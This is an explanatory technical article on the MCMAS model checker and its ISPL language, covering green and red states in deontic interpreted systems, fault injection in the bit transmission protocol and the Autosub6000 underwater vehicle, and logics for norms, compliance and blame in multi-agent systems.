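Users describe a system to MCMAS in ISPL, the Interpreted Systems Programming Language. They declare each agent's variables and actions, a protocol that lists the actions it may take in each local state, and rules for how its local state changes. In the 2005 version of ISPL, they listed an agent's green states and wrote the operator K̂ as KH. In version 1.2.2, they write a condition for the red states in a section called RedStates, and all other local states are green. Without this section, the agent has no red states.

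The excerpt below adapts the fault-free example in Imperial College London's manual to include false acknowledgements. It leaves out the receiver's protocol, the rules for how the receiver's state changes, and the other agents.

```
Agent Receiver
  Vars:
    state  : { empty, r0, r1 };
    faulty : boolean;  -- true after a false acknowledgement
  end Vars
  RedStates:
    faulty = true;
  end RedStates
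  Actions = { nothing, sendack };
  -- Protocol and Evolution sections go here
end Agent

Formulae
  AG(recack -> K(Sender, (K(Receiver,bit0) or K(Receiver,bit1))));
  AG(recack -> K(Sender, (Receiver.GreenStates ->
                 (K(Receiver,bit0) or K(Receiver,bit1)))));
  O(Receiver, (recack -> recbit));
  AG(recack -> !K(Sender, Receiver.RedStates));
end Formulae
```

AG means "in every state of every run", and the exclamation mark means "not". The variable faulty records the past fault, so R's transition rules must not reset it before the bit arrives.

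The first formula, the key property, is false in this model, and the other three are true. The second formula is recack → K̂_S^R β. The grammar of version 1.2.2 has no operator for K̂, but the formula can be written using the reduction K̂_i^j φ = K_i(g_j → φ), because the built-in statement Receiver.GreenStates is g_R and Receiver.RedStates is its negation. The third formula uses the operator O(Agent, formula), which is O_i. The fourth checks that the second is not trivially true, as it would be if S knew, whenever it had an acknowledgement, that R was faulty.

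MCMAS evaluates O over reachable states only, so the problem with axiom D arises if R can never reach a green state. To test for this, one can check the formula EF Receiver.GreenStates, which is true if some run leads to a state where R is green.

### Correctness operators in later versions

The 2009 language of Lomuscio and colleagues includes O_i, the RedStates section and the two built-in statements, but not K̂. It also has operators for what a group of agents can bring about, which users can combine with O_i. One example formula means that, as long as player 1 is functioning correctly, players 1 and 2 can together force a win at the next step. Adding O_i and knowledge to branching-time logic leaves the worst-case complexity of the checking problem unchanged (PSPACE-complete), but adding the group operators increases it.

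*MCMAS*, the longer journal paper by Lomuscio, Qu and Raimondi (2015), describes version 1.2.2 of the program and defines a language without O_i. The manual for that version also omits O_i from its formal definition of the language, but its grammar includes O(Agent, formula) and it outlines an algorithm for checking such formulas, so the program still had the operator after it had disappeared from the formal definitions.

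Leaving out the O operator makes little difference in simple cases. If there are no fairness conditions, checking O(Receiver, φ) on its own gives the same result as checking AG(Receiver.GreenStates -> φ), since both require φ in every reachable state where R is green. The two can differ inside a larger formula, because AG covers only states reachable from the current one. For example, once S has started with the bit 0, AG(Receiver.GreenStates -> bit0) is true, but O(Receiver, bit0) is false because S could have started with the bit 1.

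The latest public release of MCMAS is version 1.3.0. Imperial College London's page for the program still lists "notions pertaining to correct behaviour" among the properties it can check.

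## What the framework can and cannot say about norms for autonomous systems

Lomuscio and co-authors have applied marked states to contracts between web services and to systems with injected faults, including an underwater vehicle. In this work they use the marks as ordinary statements inside formulas about time and knowledge, and none of the formulas they print contains O_i.

### Contracts between web services

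In *Towards verifying contract regulated service composition*, Lomuscio, Qu and Solanki use green states for compliance with a contract and red states for violations. Their example has seven parties: a client, the two providers it orders software from, a testing agency, an insurer, a hardware supplier and a technical expert. Under one clause, the client may request changes until the second progress update. A later request puts the client in a red state, from which it can recover by paying a penalty or withdrawing the request.

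For each party, the designer writes two programs in WSBPEL, a standard language for business processes. One covers everything the party might do, and the other only what the contract allows. A compiler translates both into automata. In the larger one, it colours the initial state and every state that a contractual step leads to green, and the rest red. A state that both a contractual step and a forbidden step led to would be green, so the designer has to give the two histories separate states, as with false acknowledgements in the bit transmission problem.

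The compiler also generates formulas to check whether a party can complete a whole run without leaving its green states, and whether a particular red state is reachable. All of these hold in the example, so every party can keep the contract and every violation in the model can occur. The researchers added other properties by hand, including that the main provider, whenever it is in a green state, knows that the contract can still be fulfilled. This property is false because the software may repeatedly fail its tests even though the provider has kept to the contract.

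The model has about a million global states, and MCMAS checked 25 properties in about 24 seconds. O_i would not have been enough for this work, because it expresses what holds in all of an agent's green states but not whether a run can stay within them.

The method has two limitations for real contracts. MCMAS has no clocks, so the model must represent a deadline as an arbitrary choice between acting in time and being late. People also had to translate the contracts by hand from natural language.

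### Injecting faults automatically

Lomuscio and Sergot wrote the faulty versions of the bit transmission protocol by hand. Ezekiel and Lomuscio (2009), in *Combining fault injection and model checking to verify fault tolerance*, automate this step. Their compiler takes the ISPL program of a fault-free system and adds transitions in which a chosen variable flips, sticks or takes a random value. It also adds an injector, an agent that controls when these transitions happen. The injector's state records whether faults can occur in the current run ("fault") and whether one has just occurred ("injected").

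Lomuscio and Sergot tested the method with a fault that makes the receiver R acknowledge a bit it does not have. In the table, φ is the key property recack → K_S β, and AF means "eventually, on every run".

| Formula | What it tests | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| AG φ | φ holds despite the fault | false |
| AG(¬fault → φ) | φ holds in runs without faults | true |
| AG(¬injected → φ) | φ holds except just after a fault | false |
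| AG(injected → EF φ) | recovery is always possible | false |
| AG(injected → AF φ) | recovery is certain | false |

The third formula fails because an earlier fault may have produced the acknowledgement. The fourth fails because once the sender S has received an acknowledgement, it never loses the record of it. The formula shows only that the protocol cannot recover from some faulty states, although Ezekiel and Lomuscio conclude that it cannot recover. If the channel loses the false acknowledgement, φ still holds.

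The result for the second formula does not fit their definition of knowledge. S's local state contains only the bit and whether an acknowledgement has arrived. Even in a run without faults, S therefore cannot rule out that the acknowledgement was false, so K_S β is false and the formula should fail. The assumption that there are no faults has to go inside the knowledge operator, as it does in K̂. R needs the same assumption, because the injector holds the record of the fault and R cannot see it. The formula that does hold is

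recack → K_S(¬fault → (K_R(¬fault → bit = 0) or K_R(¬fault → bit = 1))).

If the injector's green states are those in which faults cannot occur, each knowledge operator here is an instance of K̂ with the injector as the agent assumed to be working correctly. So the original framework would have been useful, though the paper does not use it.

### The underwater vehicle

In *Verifying fault tolerance and self-diagnosability of an autonomous underwater vehicle*, Ezekiel, Lomuscio and colleagues applied fault injection to Autosub6000, which surveys the seafloor at depths of several thousand metres. It has travelled under sea ice, out of contact with its ship and with no chance of rescue.

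A compiler translated an engineering model of about 15,000 lines into 27 ISPL agents, which represent the vehicle's processes, its environment and a human observer on the ship. The researchers worked with the vehicle's engineers to choose 13 faults and write 85 specifications. The resulting model has about 4.7 × 10^10 reachable states, and MCMAS checked all the specifications in just under two hours.

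The five specifications they print all hold. For example, if the battery has run low and the observer sees nothing wrong with the vehicle, mission control eventually enters its first termination state. In that state, mission control knows that either the battery is low or one of four obstacle-avoidance failures has occurred, but not which.

Some of the "faults" are not departures from a specification. One is the echosounder detecting an object in the vehicle's path, which is what an echosounder is meant to do. Lomuscio and Sergot's definition allows this because red can mark any unusual condition, but such a mark gives no information about what the vehicle ought to do.

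Keeping the marks in the injectors' states also matters for diagnosis. In a deontic interpreted system an agent always knows its own colour, so if the mark were part of mission control's state, mission control would know about the fault by definition. With separate injectors, it may or may not know, and this has to be checked. Ezekiel and Lomuscio automate such checks in *A methodology for automatic diagnosability analysis* with a program that reports which faults the agents can diagnose.

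### Objections to O_i φ as a norm

Suppose a vehicle V must yield to pedestrians at crossings. If it fails to yield, it must report the failure; otherwise, it must not report one. Let F mean that V has failed to yield, and R that it has reported a failure.

One objection is that O_i φ is true whenever φ holds in every state, even if nobody requires φ. If the road is dry throughout the model, O_V (the road is dry) is true. Lomuscio and Sergot reply that O_i φ does not express an obligation. The formula then means only that the road is dry whenever V works correctly, which is harmless. But a designer who accepts this reply still needs another way to state V's obligations.

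In *A Unified Logical Framework for Reasoning about Deontic Properties* (2023), Kulicki, Trypuz and colleagues, including Sergot, do read such a formula as an obligation. They define "it is obligatory that φ" as □(green → φ), where green is a colour for the whole system, and accept that whatever is necessary is obligatory. One could exclude the dry road by also requiring that φ be false in some state, but this would not exclude mere correlations, such as the earlier case in which program 2 could crash only if program 1 had crashed too.

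Another objection is that O_V does not depend on red states and so cannot rank them. The table shows two ways of colouring the states in which V has failed to yield. In both, the states in which V has not reported the failure are red.

| Formula | Reported failure is red | Reported failure is green |
|---|---|---|
| O_V ¬F | true | false |
| O_V (F → R) | true | true |
| O_V (F → ¬R) | true | false |

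If reported and unreported failures are both red, no green state contains a failure. The last two formulas are then trivially true, and the model cannot express that V should report a failure rather than stay silent. If a reported failure is green, the duty to report is no longer trivial, but failing and reporting counts as no worse than yielding.

Pigozzi and van der Torre (2017) explain in *Multiagent Deontic Logic and its Challenges from a Normative Systems Perspective* that standard deontic logic has the same difficulty, because it divides worlds only into ideal and non-ideal ones. One remedy they discuss is to use separate operators for primary and secondary duties, which here would mean a second set of green states for the duty to report. But each further fallback duty would need another set, and which duty is primary may depend on the context.

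The other remedy is to order the worlds from better to worse. Given a failure, V ought to report it if R holds in the best worlds where F holds. Deriving V's actual duty is then difficult. V has failed, so it seems it ought to report. But V ought to yield, and if it yields it ought not to report, so it also seems it ought not to report. A logic that allows both inferences produces a conflict.

A simpler reply is to use temporal operators, since the failure comes before the report. A designer can leave both states red and check AG(F → AF R), which holds if V eventually reports every failure. This is enough for many engineering purposes, but the formula describes only what V will do. The duty to report comes only from the designer's decision to require it.

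Norms with conditions or deadlines raise a different problem. Alechina, Dastani and Logan point out in *Reasoning about Normative Update* that whether a state violates a norm can depend on the path that led to it. A designer can address this by recording the history in the local state. For example, V could have a Boolean variable that becomes true when V fails to yield and false when V reports, and the state would be red if the trip ended while the variable was true. One such variable per duty is enough, but 20 duties could multiply the number of local states by about a million.

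Recording the history in V's local state also gives V knowledge in the model that it may not have in reality. If V failed to yield because its sensors missed the pedestrian, it has no information about the failure, but in the model it knows that it failed. The model would then overstate V's ability to report the failure. The designer could put the record in the environment or a separate agent, as Ezekiel and Lomuscio do with the injector, but then the colour would no longer apply to V's local state.

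A red state does not show who is to blame. An agent's next state can depend on every agent's actions, so a lorry that pushes V onto the crossing can turn V red. A designer can use the group operators in MCMAS to check whether V can stay green whatever the others do. If it can, V could have avoided any violation. Otherwise, the designer still has to find out what happened in the particular run.

*Synchronous Agents, Verification, and Blame* (Kharraz, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2023) addresses this for two agents by recording what each attempts as well as what succeeds. In its example, two robots must lift a package together, and a robot that does not help gets a second chance. If robot 0 tries to lift twice and robot 1 does nothing, they have violated the contract, and the record shows that robot 1 failed to cooperate. A record of only successful actions would show just that nobody lifted the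 package.

### The same duties in other frameworks

Kulicki and colleagues colour transitions as well as states, using a formalism that Sergot and Robert Craven developed. In the vehicle example, every state after a failure can stay red, while the transition in which V reports is green and the one in which it drives off without reporting is red. An action is obligatory in a state if every green transition from that state involves it. V therefore has a duty to report only after it has failed, and O_V could not express a duty of this kind.

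Their example is a person with an overdue debt of £20,000 and £10,000 in cash, who can either buy a car or repay half the debt. Both choices lead to a red state, because some debt is still overdue. A rule that made every transition to a red state red would forbid even the repayment, so they apply it only to transitions from green states. They also add a norm that people with overdue debts and money to spend should repay what they can. Buying the car is then red, and the repayment is green.

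With forbidden transitions, a designer can also ask how many agents have to comply. Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge, in *Robust normative systems and a logic of norm compliance*, call a group of agents sufficient if the system meets its objective whenever all of them comply, whatever the other agents do. To test a group, the designer removes its members' forbidden transitions and checks whether the remaining system meets the objective.

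In one example, four agents share a printer, two scanners and three computers. Each agent needs one or two kinds of equipment. Once an agent has everything it needs, the norm requires it to release the equipment on its next turn. The objective is for every agent to repeatedly get what it needs. This is guaranteed if agents a, b and either c or d comply, but not if only a and b do, because c and d could then keep both scanners forever.

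Checking whether a group's compliance is enough to achieve an objective is co-NP-complete, partly because compliance by other agents can do harm. If the objective is to keep an outcome possible, another agent's compliance may remove the only way to reach that outcome. Kouvaros, Lomuscio and Pirovano address a related problem in *Symbolic Synthesis of Fault-Tolerance Ratios in Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems*. For systems with any number of agents, they compute the largest proportion of faulty agents with which a given property still holds.

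This approach suits questions such as which vehicles must yield to prevent collisions. It is less suited to the duty to report, which never arises once all of V's forbidden transitions are removed, because its failures to yield are removed with them. A designer would have to treat yielding and reporting as separate norms and test the system with only the duty to report in force.

Alechina and colleagues attach a condition, a deadline and a sanction to each norm. Once a pedestrian steps onto the crossing, V must not enter it until the pedestrian is clear, or it incurs sanction s1. If V fails to yield, it must report the failure before the trip ends, or it incurs s2 as well as s1.

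This ranks the two outcomes, but not s1 alone against s2 alone. A designer can check whether V can reach its destination without sanctions, or whether it could arrive sooner by incurring a single s1. If it could, the sanction may not deter a vehicle that puts speed first. A norm can also carry a special sanction that removes every run in which an agent breaks the norm, which makes the violation impossible.

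The designer need not record the history by hand, but the model checker still has to track which norms are in force and which sanctions have accumulated. Model checking is PSPACE-complete even for one agent, whereas ordinary branching-time formulas can be checked in polynomial time on the same kind of model.

In Rong and Ding's logic, the actions allowed to an agent can depend on what has happened before. After a failure, for example, V's only allowed actions could be those that send a report. The logic can also express duties that last until some event, such as a borrower's duty to pay interest until the loan is repaid. Every agent always has at least one allowed action, so the logic cannot describe a situation where whatever an agent does is wrong.

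The logic has an operator for what an agent's own action guarantees, which helps assign blame. If the lorry could have braked, V's action did not guarantee that V would enter the crossing. But whatever is inevitable is still obligatory, so once V is too close to stop, O_V (V enters the crossing) is true. Rong and Ding prove that their axioms are complete and that the logic is decidable, but their language has no knowledge operators, so it cannot express what V knows about its own failure.

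### What a designer must supply

Before MCMAS can check a system, someone has to supply a finite model and decide which states are red. A mistake in either can make a faulty system pass. The first checks on Autosub6000 uncovered errors in the researchers' model of the vehicle, which they then corrected. A vehicle controlled by a neural network would need a further step, because the network does not come with a list of states and transition rules that a compiler could translate.

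Kulicki and colleagues make the decision about colours easier to inspect. The designer writes the norms as rules, separately from the model of what the agents can do. For rules of the form Kulicki and colleagues allow, exactly one colouring satisfies all the rules with as little red as possible. People still have to choose the rules, but a lawyer or regulator could more easily review "V must report any failure to yield" than a list of red states.

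Another option is to check a system while it runs. *Runtime monitoring of contract regulated web services* (Lomuscio, Penczek and colleagues, 2009) describes a monitor that compares each step a service takes with a model of its green and red states. The model includes clocks, so it can represent deadlines directly. The monitor reports compliance, a violation, or an invalid transition, which is a step that does not occur in the model. An invalid transition means the model is incomplete or wrong, which a check made in advance could not have revealed. If the recorded data fit both a compliant step and a violation, the monitor reports a violation.
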